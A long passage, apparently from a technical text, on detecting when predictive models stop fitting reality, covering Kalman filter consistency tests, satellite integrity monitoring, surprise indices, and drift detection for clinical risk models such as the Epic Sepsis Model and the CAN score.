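Actual scores fluctuate, so an alarm may come earlier or later. A short window detects a large fault quickly but a small one only by chance, and a long window detects the small fault after a long wait. Using all the data since the start can be worse than either. After 90 measurements with an average score of 1, ten scores of 2.25 bring the total to 112.5, still below the limit of 124.3 for 100 measurements.

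Squaring also discards the direction of the error. If all ten measurements are 1.5 standard deviations above their predictions, the plain sum of the innovations is 15 standard deviations, while a correct filter's sum is typically about 3.2 from zero. A correct filter would produce a sum as far from zero as 15 with a probability of about 2 in a million, which is much stronger evidence of a problem than the 1.3 percent from the squares. But if the innovations alternate between 1.5 above and 1.5 below, the plain sum is zero and the problem shows up only in the sum of squares.

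A cumulative sum uses the direction of the innovations and needs no fixed window. After each measurement, the system adds the innovation, in standard deviations, to a running total and subtracts an allowance such as 0.5. If the total is negative, the system resets it to zero so that a long period of good readings can't offset a new fault. It sounds an alarm when the total passes a limit such as 5. Starting from zero, repeated innovations of +1.5 add 1 each time, so the total passes the limit at the sixth measurement. With these settings, the total gives a false alarm about once in 930 measurements when the filter is correct. A second total, with the signs reversed, covers errors in the other direction.

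### Kalman filters that report their evidence

An automated car may track another vehicle for only a few seconds, so it may have few measurements for testing its tracking filter. A filter can be rated "consistent" after three measurements or after 300, although three hardly test it. Griebel and three colleagues at Ulm University therefore built a self-assessment that produces two numbers, one for how badly the measurements fit the filter's assumptions and one for how much evidence is still missing.

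They used subjective logic, an extension of probability theory. An "opinion" in subjective logic divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes and an uncertainty, u, which represents missing evidence. With no evidence at all, u is 1. When two independent opinions, A and B, are combined, the new uncertainty is

u = u_A u_B / (u_A + u_B − u_A u_B)

Suppose a single measurement leaves an uncertainty of 0.67. By this rule two measurements leave 0.5, ten leave 0.17 and 35 leave 0.05.

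The program divides each innovation by its predicted standard deviation and sorts the result into one of several bins along the bell curve. It then compares the share of innovations in each bin with the share that the bell curve predicts. The score is the degree of conflict:

δ = ½ Σ |P(x) − G(x)| × (1 − u)

P(x) is the measured share in bin x, after the program has spread the uncertainty over the bins in fixed proportions. G(x) is the share in that bin under the bell curve. The last factor keeps the score low while there is little evidence.

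In an example with three bins, 16 percent of a bell curve lies below −1, 68 percent between −1 and +1, and 16 percent above +1. The program spreads the uncertainty in the same proportions. One innovation of +1.5 gives a conflict of 0.09 with an uncertainty of 0.67, while ten such innovations give a conflict of 0.58 with an uncertainty of 0.17. Because the bins keep the sign of each innovation, a steady bias raises the conflict more than errors of the same size in both directions.

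The program keeps a short-term opinion from the last 35 measurements and a long-term one from earlier data, so that it can react to sudden changes while still using older evidence. It gradually discounts the long-term opinion and discards it if the conflict between the two exceeds 0.25. The reported uncertainty then jumps because the conclusion is based on less data.

Griebel and colleagues tested the method in three simulations of an object moving along a line, with two sensors measuring its position, and compared it with the windowed innovation score. In the first, the measurement noise jumped during part of the run. Both methods detected the jumps after a short delay, but the new score changed more sharply and stayed steadier during the fault, while the innovation score briefly dipped. In the second, one sensor's noise rose gradually from 1 to 3 meters. Neither method clearly separated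 the faulty sensor from the healthy one until about the fortieth measurement. In the third, the object braked from 35 to 5 meters per second and later accelerated again, although the filter assumed a constant speed. Both methods flagged both changes.

The second and third simulations also suggest a way to locate the fault. When one sensor became noisier, only its own score left the normal range, but when the motion model was wrong, both sensors' scores did. The evidence for the method itself is more limited, because Griebel and colleagues show one scenario of each kind as graphs and don't report rates of false alarms or missed faults. Their results support their claim that the method is competitive with the innovation score, but don't show that the extra number leads to better decisions.

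Later work extended the method to harder tracking problems. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) deals with clutter (false detections that don't come from the tracked object) and again includes a measure of the collected evidence in its scores. *Online Performance Assessment of Multi-Sensor Kalman Filters Based on Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Heinzler and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to nonlinear filters, again in simulation. *Self-Assessment for Multi-Object Tracking Based on Subjective Logic* (2024) applies it to several objects at once, using both simulations and recorded driving data from the KITTI dataset. *Towards an Advanced Self-Monitoring Tracking Module* (Griebel, Scheible and colleagues, 2024) combines the method with the older statistical tests by feeding their results into subjective logic.

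### Bounding the undetected error in satellite navigation

A pilot approaching a runway in cloud needs to know how large an error could go undetected, not just that a test usually detects faults. In aviation, this kind of assurance is called integrity, and satellite navigation receivers can compute it from redundant measurements.

A receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. It needs four satellites because it has four unknowns to solve for: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A fifth satellite lets it check the result, because if one of the distances is badly wrong, generally no single position will fit all five. With a sixth, the receiver can usually identify the faulty satellite and exclude it. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring.

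The monitoring uses three quantities. The alert limit is the largest position error allowed for the current operation. The integrity risk is the permitted probability that the error exceeds this limit without a timely warning. The protection level is a distance that the receiver calculates from the satellites in view, large enough that the probability of an undetected error beyond it stays within the integrity risk. If the protection level is greater than the alert limit, the crew may not use the system for that operation, even if the position is accurate.

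A simplified one-dimensional example shows where the protection level comes from. Three independent instruments measure an aircraft's height, each with a standard deviation of 3 meters and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault during the approach. The system reports the average of all three. It also calculates three backup averages, each leaving out one instrument, and sounds an alarm if any of these differs from the main average by more than 4.9 meters. When all the instruments are healthy, the alarm sounds in about 1 check in 5,000.

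If one instrument fails, the backup average that leaves it out is unaffected, and the error of that backup stays within 7.0 meters 99.9 percent of the time. As long as there is no alarm, the main average is within 4.9 meters of that backup. The main average is then off by at most 4.9 + 7.0 = 11.9 meters, however badly the instrument has failed. A larger error can go undetected only if one instrument fails while the other two are unusually far off, if two instruments fail together, or, with negligible probability, if no instrument fails. The total probability of an undetected error above 11.9 meters is about 1 in 3 million.

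If that risk is acceptable, the protection level is 11.9 meters, and the crew can fly an approach with an alert limit of 15 meters. With only two instruments, the same calculation gives 18.4 meters, which is above the limit, so the crew could not fly the approach even though neither instrument had failed.

Few other situation models can support such a calculation, because the designer needs a credible probability for each fault, a reliable description of rare large errors, and redundant measurements that don't fail together. In the example, a power supply shared by all three instruments could make the bound invalid. The autopilot on the Royal Majesty lost this kind of redundancy when the cable failed.

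A diagnosis program has even less of the information this kind of monitoring needs. Nobody has several independent measurements of which disease a patient has, and a wrong diagnosis has no size in meters to compare with a limit. Above all, the calculation requires a probability for each way the model can fail, and in medicine the failure may be a disease that nobody included. Griebel and colleagues note that avionics and navigation already widely use this kind of monitoring, while interest in it for automated vehicles is more recent.

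### The surprise index for planning models

A robot's planning model may predict whether the robot will deliver its load, get stuck or turn back. These outcomes have no average or standard deviation, so the system cannot calculate an innovation. Habbema's surprise index needs only the outcomes' probabilities, because it is the sum of the probabilities of the observed outcome and every other outcome that is no more probable.

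Suppose a planner gives four outcomes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. If the third occurs, the index is the total probability of the outcomes no more likely than that one, 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If the planner instead gives 100 outcomes a probability of 0.01 each, the index is 1 whichever occurs, because all of them are equally likely. Only the first case gives any reason to doubt the model, even though the observed outcome is less probable in the second.

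*An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence* (Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel, 2015) counts only outcomes that are strictly less probable than the one observed, leaving out ties. Its index for the third outcome would be 0.03, and for any of the 100 equally likely outcomes it would be 0, the most surprising value possible. The paper gets the same 0 for sequences of fair coin tosses, although that example is meant to show that a low probability alone is no reason for suspicion. With continuous measurements the two definitions agree, because exact ties have a probability of zero.

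Another measure with the same name rises, rather than falls, as outcomes become more surprising. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) describes this surprise index, which Warren Weaver published in 1948. It divides the average probability of an outcome by the probability of the one observed, giving 7.7 for the planner's third outcome and 1 for each of the equally likely outcomes.

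To make Habbema's index practical for large Bayesian networks, Zagorecki and colleagues suggest drawing random cases from the model and fitting a bell curve to the logarithms of their probabilities. The share of the curve below the observed case's log probability approximates the index. The method relies on the network having many variables. For the planner's third outcome, it would give 0.02 rather than 0.10. Zagorecki and colleagues don't report how accurate it is on real networks. Kozniewski's doctoral dissertation, *Self-Confidence Measures of a Decision Support System Based on Bayesian Networks* (2019), found that a range of confidence measures can help indicate when such a network is likely to misclassify a case.

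Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, derived an exact formula for Gaussian models. Equally probable outcomes form ellipses around the predicted value, so everything outside the ellipse through the observed value is less probable. The index is therefore the probability that a chi-square variable exceeds the observed squared distance. The formula uses the joint distribution of all the measurements so far and doesn't require running a filter. For a linear model, however, the squared distance equals the sum of the normalized innovations squared from a Kalman filter with the same assumptions. The ten scores that add up to 22.5 give an index of 0.013, the same 1.3 percent as before.

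Ratheesh and colleagues first checked the formula on a simulated satellite positioning sensor, where it agreed well with a brute-force calculation. They then simulated a spacecraft near an orbit in the Sun–Earth system and varied the sensor's true noise variance from half to twice what the model assumed, with 100 runs for each setting. When the model was right, the index averaged 0.5, as expected, because a correct model makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The index fell to 0 when the sensor was noisier than assumed and rose to 1 when it was more accurate.

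In another test, a policy trained by reinforcement learning steered the spacecraft. Ratheesh and colleagues made the spacecraft's starting position increasingly uncertain, up to five times the variance used in training. The index stayed near 0.5 on average while the spacecraft followed its intended orbit and dropped as the spacecraft drifted away. Both happened earlier when the starting position was more uncertain. In one run, the index stayed above 0.8 for most of the orbit, then fell sharply when the spacecraft left its path.

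In these tests, the index responded to a wrong noise assumption and to a departure from a known reference orbit. All the tests were simulations, and none compared the index with another alarm on the same faults. The index also takes a lot of computation over long periods because calculating it requires inverting a covariance matrix that covers every measurement. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) uses a version that needs less computation and checks each prediction separately. A simulated robot reassesses its task when this index falls below 0.05.

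### Surprise index or likelihood

Ratheesh and colleagues prefer the surprise index to the likelihood, the probability a model gave to the observed data, which many statisticians would use to judge the model. They prefer the index because it always lies between 0 and 1 and can be interpreted as a probability, while the logarithm of the likelihood can grow without limit as data accumulate. They argue for this choice but don't test it. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), a study of programs that infer what another agent is thinking from its actions, makes a related objection to scores based on likelihood. Such a score penalizes an action that had equally likely alternatives, and its running total can never go down, so even a correct model appears to accumulate surprise.

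These arguments hold when a system has one model and needs to interpret a single value. They don't justify using the index to choose between models. Suppose the true standard deviation of the tank's innovations is 5 cm, and a rival model assumes 10 cm. Over ten typical measurements, the correct model's scores add up to 10 and its index is 0.44. The rival's scores add up to 2.5 and its index is 0.99, so choosing the model with the higher index would be a mistake. The likelihood favors the correct model by a factor of about 24, because it penalizes a model for spreading its predictions too widely.

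### Errors that pass the test

As the rival model shows, real errors look normal in all these tests when a model overstates its uncertainty. With an assumed standard deviation of 10 cm, the original innovation of 12.5 cm would score 1.56 and pass. Designers have a motive to set the variance too high because doing so reduces false alarms. An alarm that reacts only to high scores would miss this problem. A lower limit on the scores can reveal it, since a correct filter's total for ten measurements falls below 3.2 only 2.5 percent of the time.

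A filter can also adapt to a fault. Suppose the tank gauge starts to drift upward by 1 cm a minute while the true level stays the same. Each minute the filter moves its estimate 36 percent of the way toward the reading, so the estimate soon trails the gauge by about 2.8 cm. The average score is 1.3, so ten scores add up to about 13, well below the limit of 18.3. After an hour the estimate is more than half a meter too high. A cumulative sum with a small enough allowance would detect that the innovations are mostly positive, but a tank that was really filling would produce the same innovations. Only a second source, such as a flow meter on the inlet pipe, could distinguish the two.

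*Adaptive Kalman Filtering Based on Subjective Logic Self-Assessment* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that uses its self-assessment to adjust its noise assumptions while it runs. This is the right response to a sensor that has become noisier. But if the sensor has a steady bias, assuming more noise brings the self-assessment scores back to normal without removing the bias. A designer who tunes a filter this way therefore needs to record the adjustments, because a large one may be the only remaining sign of the fault.

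Even an unadjusted model with a sound variance can predict the next measurement well and still be wrong about the situation. Investigators calculated a current of 0.32 knots for the Royal Majesty, which moves a ship about 16 centimeters in a second. A model without the current would be off by 16 centimeters when predicting one second ahead, which is hard to detect when a satellite fix is off by several meters. Its prediction for the next day would be off by 8 miles. If the operator uses projections for hours ahead, the system has to test those projections too, and it can't finish the test until those hours have passed.

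## Checking a learned model against its training data and later outcomes

In medicine, it may take months before a projection can be tested. This is a particular problem for learned models, in which software fits the relationships to past records instead of an expert supplying them. A hospital program might learn from old records how age, pulse and blood tests relate to the risk of dying. Nobody lists the conditions under which those relationships hold, so the program works only as long as new patients resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. A system can check whether the model still works immediately, by comparing new inputs with the training data, or later, by comparing its predictions with what happened.

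### Three kinds of shift

If X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, the training data come from a joint distribution with two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

An input shift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(X), the mix of cases that arrive. A relationship shift, or concept shift, is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome for cases with the same inputs. An outcome-frequency shift is a change in P(Y), the share of all cases that have the outcome. If a disease becomes more common but presents the same way as before, both P(X) and P(Y | X) change.

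*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, from age alone. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, the input shift is harmless, because the training data include many of them and their risk is low and easy to predict. If the patient population becomes much older than the one in the training data, the input shift is harmful. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children changes the relationship between age and sepsis risk, even if patients' ages stay the same.

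For a numerical example, suppose a program predicts a complication from one blood marker, which is high in 20 percent of patients. In the training data, the complication occurred in 30 percent of patients with a high marker and 5 percent of the others, or 10 percent overall. The hospital keeps patients for observation if their predicted risk is above 10 percent. The table shows what happens with 400 new patients:

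| Condition | High markers | Complications predicted | Complications that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Input shift: high markers become twice as common | 160 | 60 | 60 |
| Outcome-frequency shift: the complication becomes twice as common | 98 | 44 | 80 |
| Relationship shift: the risk with a low marker rises to 11.25 percent | 80 | 40 | 60 |

A check that counts high markers would react strongly to the input shift, although the program is still right. It would react only weakly to the outcome-frequency shift, because 98 high markers is 2.2 standard deviations above the usual 80, even though complications have doubled. It cannot detect the relationship shift, because the inputs, and therefore the predictions computed from them, look the same as in training. Yet the 320 patients with a low marker now have a risk above the hospital's limit, and the program still advises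 sending them home.

### Comparing inputs with the training data

The simplest input check measures how far a case lies from the nearest cases in the training data. The system first divides each input by its typical spread, so that age and blood pressure count equally. If a new patient's distance is greater than that of 99 percent of the patients the developers set aside for testing, the system reports that the new patient is out of distribution. Developers of reactor models also need to know whether their training data cover the reactor's current state.

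The check assumes that a case's distance from the training data reflects differences relevant to the prediction, and that the model is less reliable far from that data. Both assumptions can fail. With 200 inputs, one dangerously abnormal value hardly changes the total distance, while several unusual but harmless values may change it a lot. A patient whose disease affects none of the recorded inputs looks ordinary.

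A two-sample test compares a batch of recent cases with a reference batch. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 30 percent of the training patients and 45 percent of the new ones are under 50, the gap at that age is 15 percentage points. With 400 patients in each group, a maximum gap above 9.6 points would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the reference batch is typical of conditions in which the model worked.

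With enough data, even trivial changes become statistically significant. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to rank more than 5 million patients by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In groups that large, an increase in a condition's prevalence from 20 to 20.1 percent would be about four standard errors. Kolla and colleagues therefore divided the difference between two years' averages by the spread among patients and counted only results of at least 0.1. Between 2016 and 2020, 19 inputs met this threshold, including measures of office visits, telehealth and hospital stays, and most of the change came with the pandemic.

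Testing many inputs separately also multiplies false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent false alarm rate, testing 100 unchanged inputs will produce five false alarms on average. A system can avoid this by testing the model's output, which combines the inputs according to their importance to the prediction. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several such methods for medical images. One treats a change in the predictions as a sign that a hospital has changed how it takes the images. Another, CheXstray, combines the predicted probabilities, image features and data stored with the images into a single drift score.

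### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic Systems released in 2018, shows how much a model's output can change within weeks. It gives hospital patients a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a limit. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

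Through the week of the first COVID-19 case, between 8.5 and 9.6 percent of patients set off an alert each day. The share was 10.6 percent a week later, 15 percent after two weeks and 21 percent after three. The University of Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. The combined share would have exceeded an automatic limit of 10 percent in the second week.

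That alarm would not have shown that the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker, so a larger share of them may really have been at risk. The total number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Cancellations alone could not have caused that rise, but very ill COVID-19 patients could have. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. They also note that many hospitals' procedures for responding to sepsis assume a bacterial infection and may not entirely suit COVID-19 patients.

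### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A model's probabilities can be used to estimate how often it is right. If a program labels 100 X-rays as pneumonia with a probability of 0.9 each, about 90 of those labels should be correct. This estimate is easy to compute and needs no outcomes, but it assumes that the probabilities still match the observed frequencies, which is what needs checking. The CAN score's average predicted risk was 3.7 percent in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of patients who died or entered a hospital within 90 days fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent. By 2020, an estimate based on the model's probabilities would have been about a quarter too high.

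Another method reweights past cases whose outcomes the hospital already has. Suppose a program was right for 95 percent of patients under 60 and 80 percent of older ones. Older patients made up a fifth of the test data, so the program's overall accuracy was 92 percent. If half the patients are now older, each past case from that group counts 2.5 times and each case from the younger group 0.625 times, which gives an estimated accuracy of 87.5 percent. With many inputs, a second program can estimate the weights by learning to tell past cases from new ones.

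Reweighting handles an input shift well if the old data include enough cases like the new ones. If the hospital starts treating children and has no old records of children, it has no relevant cases to reweight. The method also assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed. In the blood marker example, the estimated accuracy would stay the same even while the program sent patients home at more than twice their predicted risk.

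### Counting outcomes

Only outcomes can settle whether the relationship still holds. If a program gives 400 patients a risk of 10 percent each, it predicts 400 × 0.1 = 40 events. When the predictions are right and the patients' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is

√(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6

Sixty events would be 20 above the prediction, or 3.3 standard deviations. If the model were correct, 60 or more events would occur in about one batch in a thousand. If the patients have different risks, the expected number is the sum of the risks, and the variance is the sum of each risk multiplied by one minus that risk.

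Small errors take many more patients to detect. If the true risk is 15 percent, the average excess reaches three standard deviations after 324 patients. If it is 12 percent, that takes 2,025 patients. Patients' outcomes may also not be independent, for instance when one infection spreads through a ward and gives several patients the same complication.

The hospital also has to wait for outcomes. If it uses the program for 100 patients a week, it collects 400 in four weeks, but if the outcome is death within 90 days, it needs another 90 days for the last result. In that time the program gives advice on about 1,300 more patients. The hospital cannot shorten the wait by counting only patients whose outcome it already has, because after 30 days no patient would have survived the full 90 days, and every known outcome would be a death.

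### Calibration and ranking

A correct total can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the blood marker's relationship to risk changes, so that the risk of complications is 5 percent with a high marker and 11.25 percent with a low one. The program still predicts 40 complications among 400 patients, and 40 still occur. But it predicts 24 among the 80 patients with a high marker, where only 4 occur, and 16 among the other 320, where 36 occur.

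Statisticians therefore examine calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, at several levels of risk. *Perioperative risk scores* explains the usual measures. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average prediction with the overall event rate. The calibration slope is below 1 if the predictions are too extreme, for example if patients are given a risk near 100 percent but only 75 percent of them have the event. A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted probability over the whole range.

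A different measure, the c-statistic or area under the curve (AUC), measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If every patient's true risk halves, the ranking can stay the same while every prediction becomes twice as high as it should be.

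Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven kinds of regression and machine learning models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals. All kept their ability to rank patients, but all lost calibration. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives figures for the models that were trained on admissions from 2003 to predict acute kidney injury. By 2012, the injury rate had fallen from 7.7 to 6.2 percent and the models increasingly overestimated the risk, but the c-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients, remained around 0.75.

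The same article describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, predicted mortality rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent, while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. A check on the model's inputs could have detected the changes in patients that raised the predictions, but it would have wrongly suggested that mortality was rising.

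### Updating the calibration curve

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, built a detector that adjusts a calibration curve slightly with each new outcome. It then uses an adaptive window to test whether the gap between the curve and perfect calibration is growing.

An adaptive window keeps recent results and grows as long as the older and newer ones are similar. When they differ by more than would be expected by chance, the system drops the older part and reports drift. Suppose 40 of the first 400 patients had the event and 60 of the next 400. The two groups differ by 2.1 standard deviations. Comparing the second group with the stated risk of 10 percent would give 3.3, because chance variation in the first group would no longer count. The threshold for reporting drift must also account for the many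 places where the system could divide the window.

When drift occurs, the remaining window provides recent data for updating the model. In simulations by Davis and colleagues, these windows consisted mainly of data from after the drift began. They also report accurate drift detection in case studies. Davis's dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, adds a statistical test for choosing the simplest adequate update, which may be adjusting the predicted risks rather than refitting the whole model.

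The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe case of drift. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted whether COVID-19 patients in New York City would survive for 28 days. After every 500 new patients, the system checked calibration over the latest 2,000 and updated the models if the error passed a threshold. The updated models always outperformed the originals, but waiting for 500 more patients and 28 days of follow-up is slow compared with how quickly treatment changed during the first wave.

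### What recent hospital studies found

Kolla and colleagues ran the largest of the recent tests, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. They recalculated every patient's CAN score each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with the patient's outcome by the following March. Among patients with scores in the top tenth, the share who died or entered a hospital fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. The AUC stayed stable, but the predicted risks no longer matched outcomes for the patients at highest risk.

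Checks on the score's own output would have missed this. The CAN score ranks patients by percentile, so it places a tenth of them in the top tenth every year, whatever their actual risk. The average predicted risk did not show the change either. Among 5.5 million patients in 2020, a predicted risk of 3.7 percent amounts to about 203,000 events, but only about 163,000 occurred. Counting the events once the 90 days were over would have shown the gap.

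The score identified about 48 percent of the events in both 2016 and 2020, so the fall in accuracy among high-risk patients does not show that it got worse at finding them. Because there were fewer events overall and the same number of patients in the top tenth, identifying the same percentage of events meant that a smaller share of that group had one. Kolla and colleagues also retrained the model without the inputs they suspected of causing the drift, but this did not reduce it. Identifying which inputs have shifted therefore does not necessarily explain why the predictions fail.

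Regular retraining can limit the loss. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a 2026 simulation study using real hospital records, compared a model retrained weekly on new data with one that never changed. Weekly retraining reduced the average calibration error from 0.052 to 0.031. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), improved less, from 0.123 to 0.113.

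Most such checks cover all patients together. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a 2025 study of fairness, followed models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery from 2014 to 2023. It monitored and updated them for the whole patient population, following what it describes as current practice. As in the marker example, a correct total can hide opposite errors in two groups, so a hospital also needs to compare expected and observed events for each group. Reaching a reliable count takes longer for smaller groups.

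### Tests that allow continuous checking

If a hospital tests its model every week and each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41 percent, assuming the tests are independent. A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Conformal test martingales are sequential tests that don't assume the data follow a particular distribution.

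Such a test begins by scoring how badly each prediction missed, for example by taking the difference between the predicted and actual values. It then ranks the new score, v, among n earlier ones:

p = (number of scores larger than v + u × number equal to v) / (n + 1)

The new score counts as equal to itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If two of 99 earlier scores are larger than the new one and the rest are smaller, p lies between 0.02 and 0.03. If old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After a harmful shift, low values become more common.

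The system then bets that p will be low. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each case by a factor such as 1.5 − p. A p of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48, and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the factor averages exactly 1, so no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. Growing wealth is therefore evidence of a shift.

An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 guarantees that, if there is no shift, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If the system raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 times its starting value, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent over the whole life of the system. Laskey's bound on the conflict measure has the same form, but applies to one check at a time. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for these tests,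 uses the same limit of 100 as an example and treats the response to an alarm as a separate decision.

Each case multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5, so the wealth needs at least 12 cases to reach 100. If a shift confines p to the lower half of its range, it typically takes about 21. But if a system bets on every case, its wealth tends to shrink while nothing is wrong. After 100 normal cases its wealth would typically be about 0.01, and it would then need about 42 cases after the shift to reach 100. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that the best bet before a shift is zero. Because the system does not know when a shift will come, practical strategies spread the wealth over several bets, including no bet.

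The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed shifts. The score determines which shifts the test can detect. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses scores based only on inputs to look for input shifts, and scores that compare cases with the same outcome to look for relationship shifts.

### WATCH

A standard conformal martingale reacts to any shift, even a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones by running two martingales together. One monitors only the inputs, using each case's distance from its nearest neighbors, while the other monitors the prediction errors. When the input martingale reacts, WATCH starts reweighting the old cases to match the new mix, so that the error martingale tests whether the errors are larger than the new mix would explain.

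| Input test | Error test | WATCH's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts | Stays quiet | Mild input shift; the system has adapted |
| Reacts | Reacts | Input shift too large to adapt to |
| Stays quiet | Reacts | Relationship shift |

Prinster and colleagues gave the system 3,000 cases from a US survey of medical spending and changed the mix of people after the first 500. The model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time, as intended. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH adapted to the change and did not. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised an alarm at the strongest change but not at mild or medium ones.

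They also measured how many cases it took to detect a relationship shift in three datasets, with a lifetime false-alarm limit of 1 percent. WATCH needed between 116 and 190 cases on average, and an earlier sequential test that tracks the model's failure rate needed between 537 and 803. The standard martingale was as fast as WATCH, so the reweighting avoids unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection. WATCH's advantage over the failure-rate test shrank when both used a weaker guarantee, which allows false alarms but keeps them at least 20,000 cases apart on average. On bicycle rental data, both then needed about 155 cases.

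These delays are measured in cases with known outcomes, so a hospital that waits 90 days for each outcome must add that wait. The diagnosis can also mislead. If a pandemic changes both the patients and the relationship, both tests react, and WATCH reports an input shift that is too large. The experiments used existing datasets and staged shifts, not a hospital's live program.

Prinster and colleagues have since corrected the theory behind the method. The guarantee requires each new case to depend on which cases came before but not on their order, and the first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. The reweighting that WATCH uses meets this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

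### The reference sample

A standard conformal martingale adds every new case to its reference data, so cases that follow a shift can begin to look normal. If every error after the shift is larger than all 99 old ones, the first new case gets a p-value below 0.01. Once 99 new cases have joined the reference data, the next case's p-value can be anywhere up to about 0.5.

Keeping the original reference sample fixed solves this, but the values of p then depend on one another. With a single reference score and no shift, the first new score has a 1 in 2 chance of being larger than the reference score. If it is, the chance that the second is also larger rises to 2 in 3, because the reference score is now more likely to be low. A betting system that treated the two as independent could profit from this pattern and raise a false alarm.

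Two papers from 2026 address the problem. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) calculates the exact probability of each rank from the ranks so far and bets against those probabilities, which preserves the lifetime guarantee. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* builds on another solution, which subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty in the reference sample. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also reuses a fixed sample but does not prove that the guarantee still holds, so its false-alarm rates apply only to the data and periods in its tests.

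### A model that was never accurate

Drift tests compare the present with a reference period, so they may miss a model that performed badly from the start. The Epic Sepsis Model shows why a hospital needs to measure a model's accuracy before monitoring it for changes.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7 percent of them with sepsis. According to a co-author's summary of the study, the AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of hospitalizations. In 2023, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median warning time of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments.

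Some of the model's apparent skill came from clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that performance fell from 87 percent to 63 percent when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. A model that learns from clinicians' suspicions depends on their habits, so a change in those habits can cause a relationship shift even if the disease stays the same. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the alerts in 2023.

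In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. At a threshold that detected 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

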